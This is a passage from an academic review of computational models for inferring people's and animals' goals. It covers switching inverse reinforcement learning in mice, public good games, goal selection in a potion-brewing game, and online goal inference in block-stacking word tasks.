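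The models also differ in timing. Ashwood and colleagues fit one set of weights to all the runs, so every mouse has the same reward at second six. Zhu and colleagues let each run switch at its own time. If one mouse suddenly turns for home at second four and another at second eight, a shared set of weights can only represent a gradual change. A fairer test would give each run its own smooth weights. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) offers another alternative to discrete intentions, using reusable patterns of behaviour whose weights vary over time.

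### Switches that depend on the situation and the past

In Zhu and colleagues' labyrinth model, a mouse is as likely to stop being thirsty halfway to the port as it is just after drinking. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the chance of a switch depend on the mouse's location, $P(g_{t+1} \mid g_t, s_t)$, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*. This distribution is the three-factor model's goal-selection factor without the top-level goal.

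Suppose a mouse at the port is thirsty with probability 0.95. If mice keep any intention from one step to the next with probability 0.9, the forecast probability that the mouse is thirsty at the next step is still 0.86. If the model has instead learned that mice at the port drop this intention nine times in ten and rarely adopt it there, the forecast falls to about 0.10. A kitchen assistant could use the same kind of rule to learn that people stop filling the kettle once it is full.

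Ke and colleagues also let the reward depend on the previous location. The port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse had little reason to stay there. When the mouse was exploring, the learned reward was 0.7 for arriving at the port, 0.4 for staying and 1.0 for leaving, on a scale from 0 to 1.

They divided the recordings of the thirsty mice into 238 stretches of 500 steps and found three intentions, "water", "home" and "explore". Both additions improved predictions on held-out stretches. In a simulation where the true rewards were known, only the version with both additions recovered them accurately.

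Remembering more locations soon requires much more computation, since two locations in this maze already make 16,129 combinations. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) instead use a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step. They tested it on a simulated agent that grows frustrated. Each time the agent hits a barrier, its chance of giving up rises by 0.15, to at most 0.9. A Markov chain over two intentions can't record how many barriers the agent has hit, but the network's estimates followed the growing frustration.

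This kind of memory could also help in the earlier kettle example. There, a table of which subgoal follows which no longer used the kettle as evidence once the person fetched the cups. A recurrent network could keep that evidence, even though it doesn't explicitly represent the purpose of making tea.

On test data from the thirsty mice, Sheng and colleagues' model scored −0.65 and Ke and colleagues' model scored −0.73. If these are natural logarithms per move, as their size suggests, the models typically gave the mouse's actual move probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, respectively.

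That comparison may overstate how well the new model predicts, because the network's input at each step includes the move the mouse makes at that step. Suppose the mouse goes left with probability 0.9 under one intention and right with probability 0.9 under the other. A forecaster with no other information would give each turn a probability of 0.5. A network that receives the left turn as input can select the first intention and give that turn a probability of 0.9. If Sheng and colleagues used the network's intention weights to calculate the test score, the score doesn't measure forecasting alone.

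The model also divided recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control into four phases, which the researchers named approach or depart, grasp, carry and idle. These are steps in moving an object, so they are closer to subgoals than "thirsty" or "tired" are, but the model does not infer why the person is moving the object.

### Cooperation in public good games

Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied hierarchical inverse Q-learning to people, using 50,390 decisions by 2,938 participants in earlier public good experiments. In each round of a public good game, players decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. If each of four players gets back 0.4 tokens for every token in the pot, contributing a token earns the group 1.6 tokens but costs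 the contributor 0.6. Contributions typically start well above zero and decline over the rounds.

Hausladen and colleagues grouped participants by the shape of their contributions over time, then fitted a model with two intentions, "cooperative" and "defective", to each group. The model's state was the average contribution of the other players. It recovered familiar types, such as people who never contribute and people who always do.

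It also suggested a type of participant that earlier studies had mostly classed as confused or left unexplained. These "Switchers" made up 21.4% of participants and had a 39–48% chance of changing intention each round. Hausladen and colleagues argue that switching is a distinct way of making decisions rather than noise, but in their appendix they attribute the model's poorer fit for this group to "decision noise".

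The two are hard for a forecaster to tell apart. In the earlier example, a belief of 0.75 became a forecast of 0.70. With a 45% chance of switching, the same belief becomes a forecast of 0.525, so knowing a Switcher's intention in this round barely helps predict their intention in the next.

Switchers made up 41% of participants in 7-round games, 10% in 20-round games and none in 30-round games. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people may start out uncertain and settle down with experience. However, the 7-round games had groups of 10, 40 or 100 players, while the longer games had groups of three to five. People may instead behave less consistently when their own contribution hardly affects the average.

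### How many intentions, and what to call them

The researchers had to choose the number of intentions, and prediction alone rarely settled it:

| Study and data | What the scores favoured | Number used | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, labyrinth | 2, after a penalty for complexity | 2 | Best penalised score |
| Zhu and colleagues, two water spouts | 2 or 3, after a penalty | 3 | Easier to interpret biologically |
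| Ke and colleagues, labyrinth | Little gain beyond 4 | 3 | The fourth only split "explore" in two |
| Sheng and colleagues, labyrinth | Still improving at 6 | 3 | Known events in the task and comparison with earlier work |
| Sheng and colleagues, robot arm | Still improving at 6 | 4 | Further phases were too short to name |
| Hausladen and colleagues, public good games | Still improving at 5, but 1 after a penalty | 2 | Largest gain in prediction |

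In the last row, going from one intention to two raised the test log-likelihood by 0.66, and each further intention up to five raised it again. But the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, got worse by 75.2 with the second intention, so by that measure alone one intention was best. Hausladen and colleagues chose two because that step brought the largest improvement and the smallest penalty.

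The number of intentions found also depends on how researchers divide the recordings. Ashwood and colleagues kept only runs that resembled each other, and Zhu and colleagues used similarly short, uniform runs of about 20 steps. When Ke and colleagues used stretches of 500 steps, they found a third intention, "explore", in the thirsty mice.

The researchers chose the names by looking at the fitted behaviour. Ke and colleagues label a mouse's heading for the entrance "home", after the destination. Zhu and colleagues label it "tired", a bodily condition that neither study measured.

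In the public good games, Hausladen and colleagues took the names "cooperative" and "defective" from plots of people's contributions, then used a program to match each fitted intention to the peaks in those contributions. Because the labels come from the contributions, it is unsurprising that people contribute more under the "cooperative" intention, and this can't confirm that they meant to cooperate.

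### From better predictions to real goals

A switching model can predict well even when the subject doesn't have the goals it lists. One reason is that the method can find a reward for almost any behaviour. Zhu and colleagues' solver relies on a consequence of the Boltzmann formula:

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \log P(a \mid s) - \log P(b \mid s)$$

Suppose a mouse turns left at a junction 80% of the time purely out of habit. The solver assigns the left turn a value $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ higher than the right turn, then finds rewards that produce this difference. It can do this for any action frequencies, as long as none are zero, so a close fit is no evidence that the mouse wants anything on the left.

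The labyrinth studies test their models only on further runs through the same maze. A better test would be to move the water port or block the usual route. A mouse that wants water should look for another way to reach it, while a mouse acting from habit would probably keep making the old turns for a while.

Ke and colleagues offer some evidence that rewards capture more than recurring patterns of behaviour. They modelled mice in an empty arena as moving between nine kinds of behaviour, such as sniffing and grooming. Their models predicted the mice's behaviour better than two other models that also switch between modes but have no rewards. The learned rewards also correlated with the mice's dopamine levels at 0.40 and 0.48 in two of the five modes, but only at 0.04 to 0.27 in the others. The dopamine comparison is a valuable check because it doesn't rely on the behaviour used for fitting,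 but the correlation is modest.

The same experiment shows the risk of assuming that the model that predicts best is also the truest account of the behaviour. Letting rewards depend on the past made predictions worse. Ke and colleagues suspect that the way they prepared the data blurred the timing, but they also conclude that the behaviour doesn't depend on longer memory. If the timing was blurred, the prediction scores can't support that conclusion.

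A single goal can also look like a switch between goals. Some players in the public good games contribute early to encourage others, then stop once they can profit from those contributions. They want money throughout, but a model with two intentions represents this as a switch from cooperation to defection. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer one reward that depends on what has already happened. A reward for drinking and then going home could explain a thirsty mouse's run without any change of goal.

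Other intentions look more like strategies. In another of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, mice chose between two spouts, and the one that gave water sometimes changed. A mouse the model labelled "exploiting" stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that hadn't, and it chose the correct spout 86% of the time. A "disengaged" mouse chose at random after a failure, and an "exploring" mouse switched spouts whether or not the last one had given water, though the mouse may have wanted water in all three cases.

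A change of belief can have the same effect. *Belief dynamics extraction* (Kumar, Wu and colleagues, 2019) fitted a switching model to the behavior of macaques that moved between two food boxes, and interpreted the hidden states as the animal's beliefs about where food was available. Likewise, someone who walks from the tea cupboard to the coffee machine may still prefer tea but have found the tin empty.

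Fatigue is harder to classify. Ashwood and colleagues attribute the growing value of home to fatigue and satiation, which could give a mouse a new goal, such as resting, or merely weaken its old one. A model that must assign every move to a rewarded intention will represent both cases as a goal.

### Use in assistance

None of these studies used its model to assist a person. Sheng and colleagues' model needs the complete recording before it starts, which they say "precludes real-time intention monitoring". They also tried a version that could work in real time. It predicted about as well, but the rewards it produced were harder to interpret. Jain and Argall's robot arm did help people while they moved, but its designers set the rate of goal change by hand.

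Once fitted, a hidden Markov model could run in real time, since the forecast of 0.70 in the earlier example used only past moves. Collecting enough data may be harder. Ashwood and colleagues say their method needs more than a hundred runs, and a person who makes breakfast once a day would take over three months to supply them.

An assistant can give some kinds of help even if it mistakes a habit for a plan, or a plan for a habit. If someone always fetches cups after filling the kettle, the assistant can bring the cups without knowing whether the person is acting out of habit or planning to serve tea. It needs to know the purpose only when the usual routine fails, such as when the kettle is broken.

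## Experiments on how people choose their own goals

In the labyrinth and public good studies, researchers had to infer hidden chains of intentions and then name them. Experimenters can avoid this by having people openly choose a goal before pursuing it. Such experiments are fairly new because most psychologists assign the goal themselves.

In *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) argue that psychologists can study how people choose goals much as they study how people choose actions. People value some goals more than others and tend to choose those they value more. Someone may want to become a doctor for the salary, because a parent is one, or because medicine seems suitably challenging. Once chosen, the goal determines which actions are useful and which results feel rewarding. In the three-factor model, this amounts to a Boltzmann choice among goals followed by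 a Boltzmann choice among actions.

### Choosing which potion to brew

*Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024) used an online game to study the upper-level choice of which goal to pursue. On each of 144 turns, a player picked one of six potions to make and then added ingredients to a cauldron. The flask filled if the ingredients and their order were right, and otherwise stayed empty. The 175 players were students who received course credit for taking part. They got no points or bonus for success, and nobody told them to learn every recipe.

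Four potions needed two ingredients, and two potions needed four ingredients. Each potion had four possible ingredients, and a player could use each ingredient only once per attempt, so a two-ingredient potion had 12 possible recipes and a four-ingredient potion had 24. Some recipes were related. For example, one four-ingredient recipe was two of the two-ingredient recipes in a row.

The researchers wanted to know which signals guide the choice of potion. One candidate is performance, a running average of the player's success with each potion. Another is observed learning progress, which tracks how quickly that success is changing. They proposed a third, *latent learning progress*, which also covers progress that doesn't yet show in the results. For example, someone trying a lock's combinations one by one fails until the last attempt, so their observed progress stays at about zero, but they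 make latent progress because each failure rules out a combination.

They measured latent learning progress for potion $g$ as

$$L(g) = 1 - \frac{\text{recipes tried}}{\text{possible recipes}}$$

until the player first succeeded, and as 0 after that. Despite its name, this number falls as the player gets closer to the answer, because it is the share of recipes still to try.

The model keeps a running estimate $V_f(g)$ of each signal $f$ for each potion. After every attempt, the estimate for the chosen potion moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the newest value. The probability of choosing potion $g$ is then

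$$P(g) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_f \beta_f V_f(g)\right)}{\sum_{g'} \exp\left(\sum_f \beta_f V_f(g')\right)}$$

The researchers wrote this formula and the signals by hand, and fitted $\alpha$ and the weights $\beta_f$ to the players' choices.

The reported group averages imply mean weights of about −4.0 for performance and −2.8 for latent learning progress. Both are negative, so players tended to avoid potions they could already make and to favour those they were close to solving. Suppose a player chooses between a potion they have mastered, one for which they have tried half the recipes without success, and one they haven't tried. If the running estimates have converged, the weighted sums are −4.0, −1.4 and −3.5. The player then chooses the half-solved potion with probability 0.83, the new one with 0.11 and the mastered one with 0.06.

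Every model in the comparison included performance:

| Signals added to performance | Estimated share of players |
|---|---|
| Latent learning progress | **0.63** |
| Latent learning progress and related recipes | 0.22 |
| Observed learning progress | 0.12 |
| Related recipes | 0.04 |
| None | 0.00 |

The "related recipes" signal represents a direct liking or dislike for potions whose recipes overlap. The 0.22 is uncertain because, in simulations, the researchers had some difficulty distinguishing that model from the best one. The comparison ranks the models but doesn't measure how often the best one would correctly predict a player's next potion.

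Related recipes affected choices indirectly. Players needed about 17 attempts to solve the four-ingredient potion that combined two shorter recipes, compared with 22 for the other four-ingredient potion. They also chose it slightly less often (on 18% of turns rather than 21%), presumably because they finished with it sooner. But none of the models represents a player who makes a simple potion in order to learn a harder one. In the models, the choice depends on the player's past attempts, without any top-level goal.

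### Differences between players

The researchers sorted the players into four groups by their behaviour. The largest, with 75 players, learned quickly and used the related recipes. Another 53 struggled with the four-ingredient potions but chose them more often. A group of 39 switched frequently and learned little, and their choices depended less on either signal. With that group's average weights, the half-solved potion in the example above would have a probability of 0.72 instead of 0.83.

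The remaining eight players kept making a few potions they had already mastered. One of them explained, "I used the one that let me win each time." The average weights predict the opposite, so an assistant that relied on them would be wrong about such a user on almost every turn. It would have to learn each person's weights.

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from the same players in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. The players repeated the previous potion on 54% of turns, compared with the 17% expected if they had drawn at random from the six potions. The changing-goal rule from the maze experiments could match the 54% with $\gamma = 0.55$, but it would make players as likely to leave a potion just before solving it as long after.

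They also gave a text version of the game to five language models, which a designer might hope to use in place of users. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B repeated the previous potion on 93–94% of turns. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, did so on only 35%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 53%, which is close to the rate for people, but it spread its choices less evenly over the six potions than people did. Models released after 2025 may choose differently from these five.

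### Goals that people invent

People also make up goals, rather than choosing from a menu as the potion players did. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, asked people to invent a single-player game in a simulated child's bedroom, and collected 98 games. They translated each game by hand into a *reward-producing program*, which takes a record of what a player did and returns a score. For a game of throwing balls into a bin, the program checks that the player held a ball, that the ball then flew freely and that it came to rest in the bin. Unlike a single target state, a program can express a goal that involves a sequence of events, such as bouncing a ball off the wall and catching it.

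The games had a lot in common. They included throwing balls and stacking blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls. The five most frequent patterns made up almost half of all the program pieces the researchers counted, although half of the 126 different patterns appeared only once.

To learn what makes a goal plausible, Davidson and colleagues made 1,024 damaged copies of each game by replacing random parts of its program. They fitted a score that ranks the real games above the damaged ones. The score combines 89 features, such as whether the parts of a game fit together and whether players had ever done anything similar in the room. They then used the score in a search program to generate new games.

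A hundred other people rated a mixture of real and generated games. They found games with higher scores easier to understand, more fun to play and more human-like, but also less difficult and less creative. So typical goals seem to get higher scores, which is reasonable for a goal prior. The score could extend the prior from a short list to an unlimited set of games, but it doesn't depend on what the person was doing before or why they want to play.

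Programs also suit some goals better than others. Davidson and colleagues left out six games that were unclear or underspecified, and they say it isn't obvious how to write a program for "I want to do well in school". The same is true of many top-level goals.

### Inferring an invented goal from play

A follow-up study, *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025), collected 394 goals in a simpler game, where each attempt is one launch of a ball. Players invented a goal, set its points, predicted its difficulty, tried it at least six times and then rated its difficulty again. The game has only 36,000 possible shots (100 levels of power times 360 angles), so a computer can score all of them under any goal.

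This made it possible to measure how much precision a goal requires. For some goals, changing the best shot by a degree or two loses most of the points. Players scored lower on these goals and afterwards rated them somewhat harder ($r = 0.22$), but their predictions beforehand showed no such relationship. A goal-selection model should therefore use the difficulty people expect, which may be quite different from the actual difficulty.

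The researchers then tried to infer a player's goal from the shots, using inverse planning with programs as the goals:

1. Score every possible shot under each candidate goal.
2. Blur the scores, so that a near miss gets some credit.
3. Convert them into shot probabilities with the Boltzmann formula.
4. Multiply the probabilities of the player's shots, and pick the goal with the highest product.

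This method identified the right goal more often than chance when the program chose among two to eight goals invented for the same level. But each shot is weak evidence. On goals held out from fitting, the average log-likelihood per shot was −9.61, compared with −10.49 for random shooting. If these are natural logarithms, a typical shot was only 2.4 times as likely under the player's real goal as under random shooting. Over six such shots the factor grows to about 200, but a rival goal may explain the same shots almost as well.

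The method is a proof of concept. It needs a list of candidate goals, rather than proposing goals from partial evidence, and it treats all the candidates as equally likely beforehand. A learned prior could change its answers. For example, if a player's shots are three times as likely under goal A as under goal B, but people invent goals like B ten times as often as goals like A, B is still the better guess, with a probability of 0.77.

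### What infants infer from effort

People can also reveal how much they value a goal by what they are willing to do for it. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) tested whether infants use this information. In their first experiment, an animated figure jumped a low barrier to reach one target but refused to jump a medium barrier for it. To reach the other target, the figure jumped the medium barrier but refused to jump a high one.

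If the figure acts only when the reward exceeds the effort, and the barriers take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to cross, then the first target is worth between 1 and 2 units and the second between 2 and 3. An observer who reasons this way should expect the figure to choose the second target when both are equally easy to reach. The infants seemed to expect this, because they looked longer when the figure chose the first one. Two further experiments replaced the barriers with ramps and gaps, to check that the infants weren't responding only to height or distance. Across all 80 infants, the average looking time was 27.0 seconds when the figure chose the less valued target and 21.6 seconds when it chose the more valued one.

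Liu and colleagues conclude that infants already see choosing a goal as weighing reward against cost. The experiments relied on looking time, an indirect measure, and tested only physical effort, not risk or the effort of planning. They also concern how observers interpret others' choices, so they can't establish that people choose their own goals this way.

### A goal-selection factor

The findings suggest a replacement for random goal choice:

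$$P(g \mid G, g_{t-1}, s_t) \propto \exp\big(w_V V - w_C C + w_L L' + w_K K\big)$$

$V$ is how much goal $g$ contributes to the top-level goal $G$, and $C$ is the cost the person expects. $L'$ is the share of possible solutions the person has already ruled out, or 0 once they have solved the problem. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues also tested this reversed measure, and it did best in their comparison too. $K$ is 1 if $g$ is the goal the person already has, and 0 otherwise. The situation $s_t$ has to include what the person has tried so far.

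In an invented example, someone wants bread and is partway through working out a sourdough recipe. The learning weight is 5 and the other weights are 1. Buying a loaf has a value of 3 and a cost of 1, while baking has the same value and a cost of 3, so value and cost alone give baking a probability of 0.12. If the person has ruled out half of the possible recipes, learning adds 2.5 to baking and the probability rises to 0.62. If baking is also the goal they already have, persistence adds 1 and the probability rises to 0.82. An assistant whose model left out learning and persistence would probably offer to fetch a loaf.

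None of these experiments fitted all four terms together, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. For cost, *Neural and computational mechanisms of effort under the pressure of a deadline* (2026) models the value of an option in people's own choices as $R - kE^2$, where $R$ is the reward and $E$ is the physical effort, so doubling the effort quadruples the cost. Goals may also have a mental cost. Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, found that people learned less well as the number of goals they had to keep track of rose from one to four, but didn't test whether people avoid mentally costly goals.

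There is more direct evidence that people persist with their goals. *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024) reports that people often stick with a goal when better options appear. In *Building momentum* (Aenugu and O'Doherty, 2025), people gave too much weight to the progress they had already made, even when another goal was more likely to succeed. An observer who sees someone keep making sacrifices for a goal may therefore conclude that they value it highly, when they are partly reluctant to give it up.

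In the potion game, adding a tendency to repeat choices improved the fit, but latent learning progress still performed best in the comparison. This supports including both terms, although they often favour the same goal.

The value term has the least support, at least in the form an assistant needs, because no experiment here varied a person's higher purpose and measured how their choice of subgoals changed. Molinaro and Collins also acknowledge in their review that a person's goals determine what they find rewarding, so rewards can't fully explain the choice of goals. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) proposes choosing goals by weighing how finely each goal makes a person distinguish situations against the resources needed to reach it. The factor above avoids this circularity for subgoals by taking their value from $G$, but it doesn't explain where $G$ comes from.

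### From games to household and work goals

The fitted weights from the potion game shouldn't be used to predict what people will cook at home. With a weight of −4.0 on performance, and the other signals equal, a cook would be about 55 times less likely to choose a dish that always works than one that always fails. A negative weight makes sense in a game where the players had little to gain except learning, but at home people make tea because they want tea, however often they have made it before.

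The learning term is most likely to matter when someone takes up a hobby or a new tool at work, and it should be close to zero for routine chores. The effort and persistence terms seem more likely to carry over to everyday life, since tired people avoid effort at home too, and Molinaro and Collins connect reluctance to switch goals with the sunk cost fallacy. Many goals at work come from a manager or a deadline, and the potion game has no such goals. A designer could reasonably keep the form of the factor and fit its weights to each user, starting with choices where the user has stated their goal.

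## The block-word task: inferring goals from an unlimited set

Researchers supplied the candidate goals in the physics game, and the kitchen recogniser had a written menu, but nobody could list everything a person might want to do. Inferring goals without a list requires inverse planning fast enough to run while the person acts, and a way to generate candidate goals as it runs.

### People who plan a few steps ahead

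Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) tried to make goal inference faster in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. Their method, sequential inverse plan search, assumes that a person plans a little, acts, and then plans again. In one of their test games, an agent crosses a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. An agent that uses its only key on the first of two doors to the blue gem gets permanently stuck.

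People watching this still conclude that the agent wants the blue gem. A Boltzmann model doesn't, because it assumes that the agent knows the value of every state and makes mistakes only in individual moves. In one such case, it inferred that the goal was the red gem. A recogniser that compares optimal plans returned to equal odds for all three gems, because the agent could no longer reach any of them. In another failed attempt, the agent could still reach the yellow gem, and this recogniser inferred that yellow was the goal.

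In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, the agent searches for a route by exploring possible states one at a time. It explores state $s$ next with probability

$$P(s) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{c(s) + h(s,g)}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here $c(s)$ is the cost of getting to $s$, $h(s,g)$ is a rough estimate of the remaining distance to goal $g$, and $\gamma$ sets how random the search is. The search ends when it finds the goal or has explored a random number of states, 38 on average with the settings in the main tests. The agent follows the route to the last state it explored, and plans again when that route runs out or something unexpected happens. If $h$ ignores locked doors, the agent will sometimes head straight for the blue gem and waste its key, and the failed plan is then good evidence that the blue gem is its goal.

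### The particle filter, step by step

The observer can't consider every plan the agent might have made, so it keeps a collection of guesses called *particles*. Each particle pairs a goal with a partial plan for reaching it.

1. Draw a goal for each particle from the goal prior, and give every particle the same weight.
2. When the agent moves, extend each particle's plan by running the short search above, but only if the plan doesn't already cover this step.
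3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the observed state, given where its plan puts the agent.
4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, copy the heavy ones and drop the light ones.
5. For difficult cases, try changing some particles. Either switch to a goal near the agent's current state, or replan from the point where the plan and the agent parted ways.
6. Take each goal's share of the total weight as its probability.

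Step 2 accounts for most of the time saved, because the observer never has to plan all the way to every goal in advance. Step 3 allows for errors in the observed position with a standard deviation of 0.25 squares, so a plan that is one square off makes the observation $e^8$ (about 3,000) times less likely than an exact one. This rules out wrong guesses quickly, but step 5 can bring a goal back if the agent turns round to fetch a forgotten key.

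The table compares the method with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which computes a Boltzmann policy for every goal beforehand. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the true goal ranked highest three quarters of the way through.

| Task | Goals | Accuracy: plan search | Accuracy: inverse RL | Seconds per step: plan search | Seconds per step: inverse RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.67 | **0.92** | 2.55 | **0.16** |
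| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | **0.74** | 0.33 | **0.86** | 154 |
| Block words | 5 | **0.91** | 0.56 | **4.15** | 63.6 |
| Computer intrusion | 20 | **0.87** | 0.05 | **28.0** | 1,069 |

The rival method's scores for gems and intrusion are at chance level because its planner never finished. When the researchers let it focus on the states in the test paths, which no real observer could know beforehand, it scored 0.80, 0.96 and 1.00 on the last three tasks. For agents that acted optimally, the recogniser based on optimal plans was right every time by this point, though it needed up to 30 times as much computation. The new method's advantages are therefore speed and handling of failure, more than accuracy on well-executed plans.

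In a pilot study, eight people inferred goals from ten paths through the gem maze, six of which were flawed. The method's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for inverse reinforcement learning. When five people played the games themselves, the method ranked their true goal first in 79% of gem paths and 73% of block paths.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the method is limited because it needs a finite list of goals and treats each goal as final instead of as a step towards something else.

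### Misspelled goals

In the block-word task, someone stacks lettered blocks into a tower that spells a word from top to bottom, and an observer guesses the word. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) used a version with five listed words and added mistakes in the goal itself. In one animation, the agent wants to spell "pear" but stacks "paer" before correcting it. People recognised "pear" as soon as all four letters were up. A Boltzmann model gave "reap" a higher probability because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

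Alanqary and colleagues add a goal transition, $P(g_t \mid g_{t-1}, g_0)$, to their model. At each step, there is a small probability that the intended word $g_0$ becomes scrambled, or that a scrambled version changes back to $g_0$. The full model's inferences correlated at 0.86 with the judgments of 27 people. The transition has the same form as the goal-selection factor without the situation, but the lower goal here is a mistaken version of the higher one rather than a step towards it. The paper also does not address how people come up with candidate goals.

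### Completing a partial word

In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) gave observers no list of possible goals. Observers knew only that the goal was an English word of three to eight letters, and the blocks in each scenario could spell between 145 and 807 words. Checking every word took a computer at least seven seconds per action.

The researchers suggest that people instead complete what they see. The tower "ink" brings "pink" to mind, much as a boiled kettle suggests tea. Their model does this with a table of letter sequences learned from word frequencies. After each action, it proposes $N$ words that complete a partial word, starting with the tower the person has just added to. If that tower doesn't look like part of a word, the model considers whether the person moved a block to get at one underneath. Each new word $g$ then gets the weight

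$$w(g) = \frac{P(g)\; P(a_{1:t} \mid g)}{Q(g \mid s_t, a_t)}$$

The numerator is the word's prior probability times the probability of all the actions so far if that word is the goal. The denominator, $Q$, is the probability of proposing the word. Dividing by $Q$ keeps a word from counting more just because it is more likely to be proposed. The model also uses the latest action to reweight its older guesses, then samples $N$ guesses in proportion to their weights and merges duplicates.

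Inverse planning lets a model discount words that fit the letters but not the person's actions. In one scenario the candidates included "make", "fake" and "take", and the person put the M on top of the F. Suppose, to simplify the layout, that "ake" is already standing, the person has just lifted the M off the T, and all three words are equally likely so far. The M can go on the table, the F, the T or "ake". Putting it on the F wastes two actions if the goal is "make", because the M should go straight onto "ake". It also wastes two if the goal is "fake", because the F will have to be uncovered again. It wastes none if the goal is "take". With $\beta = 1$, the value the researchers fitted, the probability of this move is 0.10 if the goal is "make", 0.06 if it is "fake" and 0.44 if it is "take". The probability of "take" therefore rises from one third to 0.74. A model that only completes words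 would leave the three words equally likely, because all of them still complete "ake".

The proposals can also mislead the observer. In a *garden-path* scenario, the first moves suggest one word but are preparation for another. In one such scenario, "atom" and "custom" looked likely early on, and after eight actions both people and the model with $N = 2$ still favoured them. A version that only completed words had dropped them, but this was because it keeps no memory of earlier guesses and simply followed the latest move.

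### How people guessed

One hundred people each saw 8 of 16 scenarios. At each pause, they could type any number of guesses and delete old ones. They earned more for a correct guess if they had fewer guesses listed. The scenarios were of four kinds, featuring easy completions, completions that were irrational given the actions, garden paths, or uncommon words.

The researchers compared sets of guesses by intersection over union, which is 0 when two sets share nothing and 1 when they are identical. Compared with people's guesses, the full model scored 0.33 to 0.36, depending on $N$, while checking every word scored 0.31 and completion alone scored 0.30 to 0.32. Two halves of the participants scored 0.44 against each other. The full model's lead was small overall but clearer where completion suggested irrational words. In those cases, people were also much more accurate than completion alone.

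With two guesses, the full model gave the true word an average probability of 0.18 and took 0.08 seconds per action. Checking every word gave 0.15 and took 7.3 seconds. The shortcut could be more accurate here because checking every word is the best method on average only if the prior is right, and the researchers had chosen these 16 cases by hand. Any single run with two guesses is unreliable, though. An assistant would do better with 20, which cut the standard deviation of the true word's probability from 0.22 to 0.07 and still took under half a second.

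### Programs with subgoals

The letter model completes goals but still treats the word as the final goal. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* deals with tasks that have subgoals. A model trained on images and text sees one to three demonstrations and proposes candidate goals in the form of short Python programs. For "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order", the program finds the utensils in the scene, sorts them and returns a subgoal for each. In another kitchen, the same program returns different subgoals. In the three-factor model, this program is the top-level goal, and it determines the next subgoal from the scene and what is already done. The method thus infers a rule for selecting subgoals, but the rule is deterministic.

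A planner scores each program by how rational the demonstration would be if that program were the goal. A detour supports a subgoal only if a more direct plan would otherwise have been better, just as people in the maze experiments ignored bends that only went round a wall. A demonstration also supports a goal if it would be unlikely to satisfy that goal by chance. For example, if only 2% of the easy ways to put a mug on a coaster keep it upright throughout, one demonstration that does so favours "keep it upright" by 50 to 1, and three favour it by 125,000 to 1. The proposing model uses the scores to revise its programs, usually for three rounds.

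On simulated tasks such as moving all the triangles to the bottom left, the inferred program worked in 30% of new layouts after one demonstration and 59% after three. Without the planner's scores, it worked in 19% and 22%. On harder tasks with conditions or counting, it worked in 24% after three demonstrations with the scores and 14% without. The researchers also taught a real robot arm four sorting and tidying tasks. The method found the right program for three of the four. After three demonstrations, its plans succeeded in 57% of reconstructed new scenes, compared with 10% without the scores. On the physical arm, missed grasps and dropped objects caused further failures.

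The method gives up the main strength of sequential inverse plan search. If someone holds a mug over the coaster but puts it down elsewhere, the method assigns zero probability to every program that ends with the mug on the coaster. It also learns from finished demonstrations, so it can't help during the first one.

### Users with unusual goals

In the block-word model, statistics about which letters go together act as a learned goal prior. They set the prior $P(g)$ and determine which words the model considers. Strong evidence can overcome a low prior, but only for words the model considers.

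The researchers tested this with the word "chump", using moves that also suggested "jump" and "hump". Most people didn't think of "chump" until the last of the 12 actions, and the model with two guesses largely missed it too. A model that checked every word gave "chump" a substantial probability after ten actions, despite its low prior. If a model has a 2% chance of proposing a word on each guess, it misses that word 96% of the time with two guesses and 36% of the time with fifty.

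The same would happen to someone who boils water to dye a shirt. An observer that learned its completions from recipes would propose tea, pasta and eggs, and inverse planning would pick the best of these. Because the weights are scaled to add up to one, the observer could give a wrong goal a high probability. A designer could guard against this by checking the weights before scaling them. If they are all low, none of the guesses explains the actions well, and the real goal is probably missing.

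The source of the statistics also matters. Raw word frequencies from ordinary text matched people's guesses poorly. The best fit came from flattening the frequencies so that, with the usual formula, a word 10,000 times as common was only ten times as likely. What people write about most is a poor guide to what they will spell in a game, and web recipes may be no better a guide to what one household cooks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest learning the prior and the proposals from people's own guesses. An assistant could similarly learn from its user's past goals.

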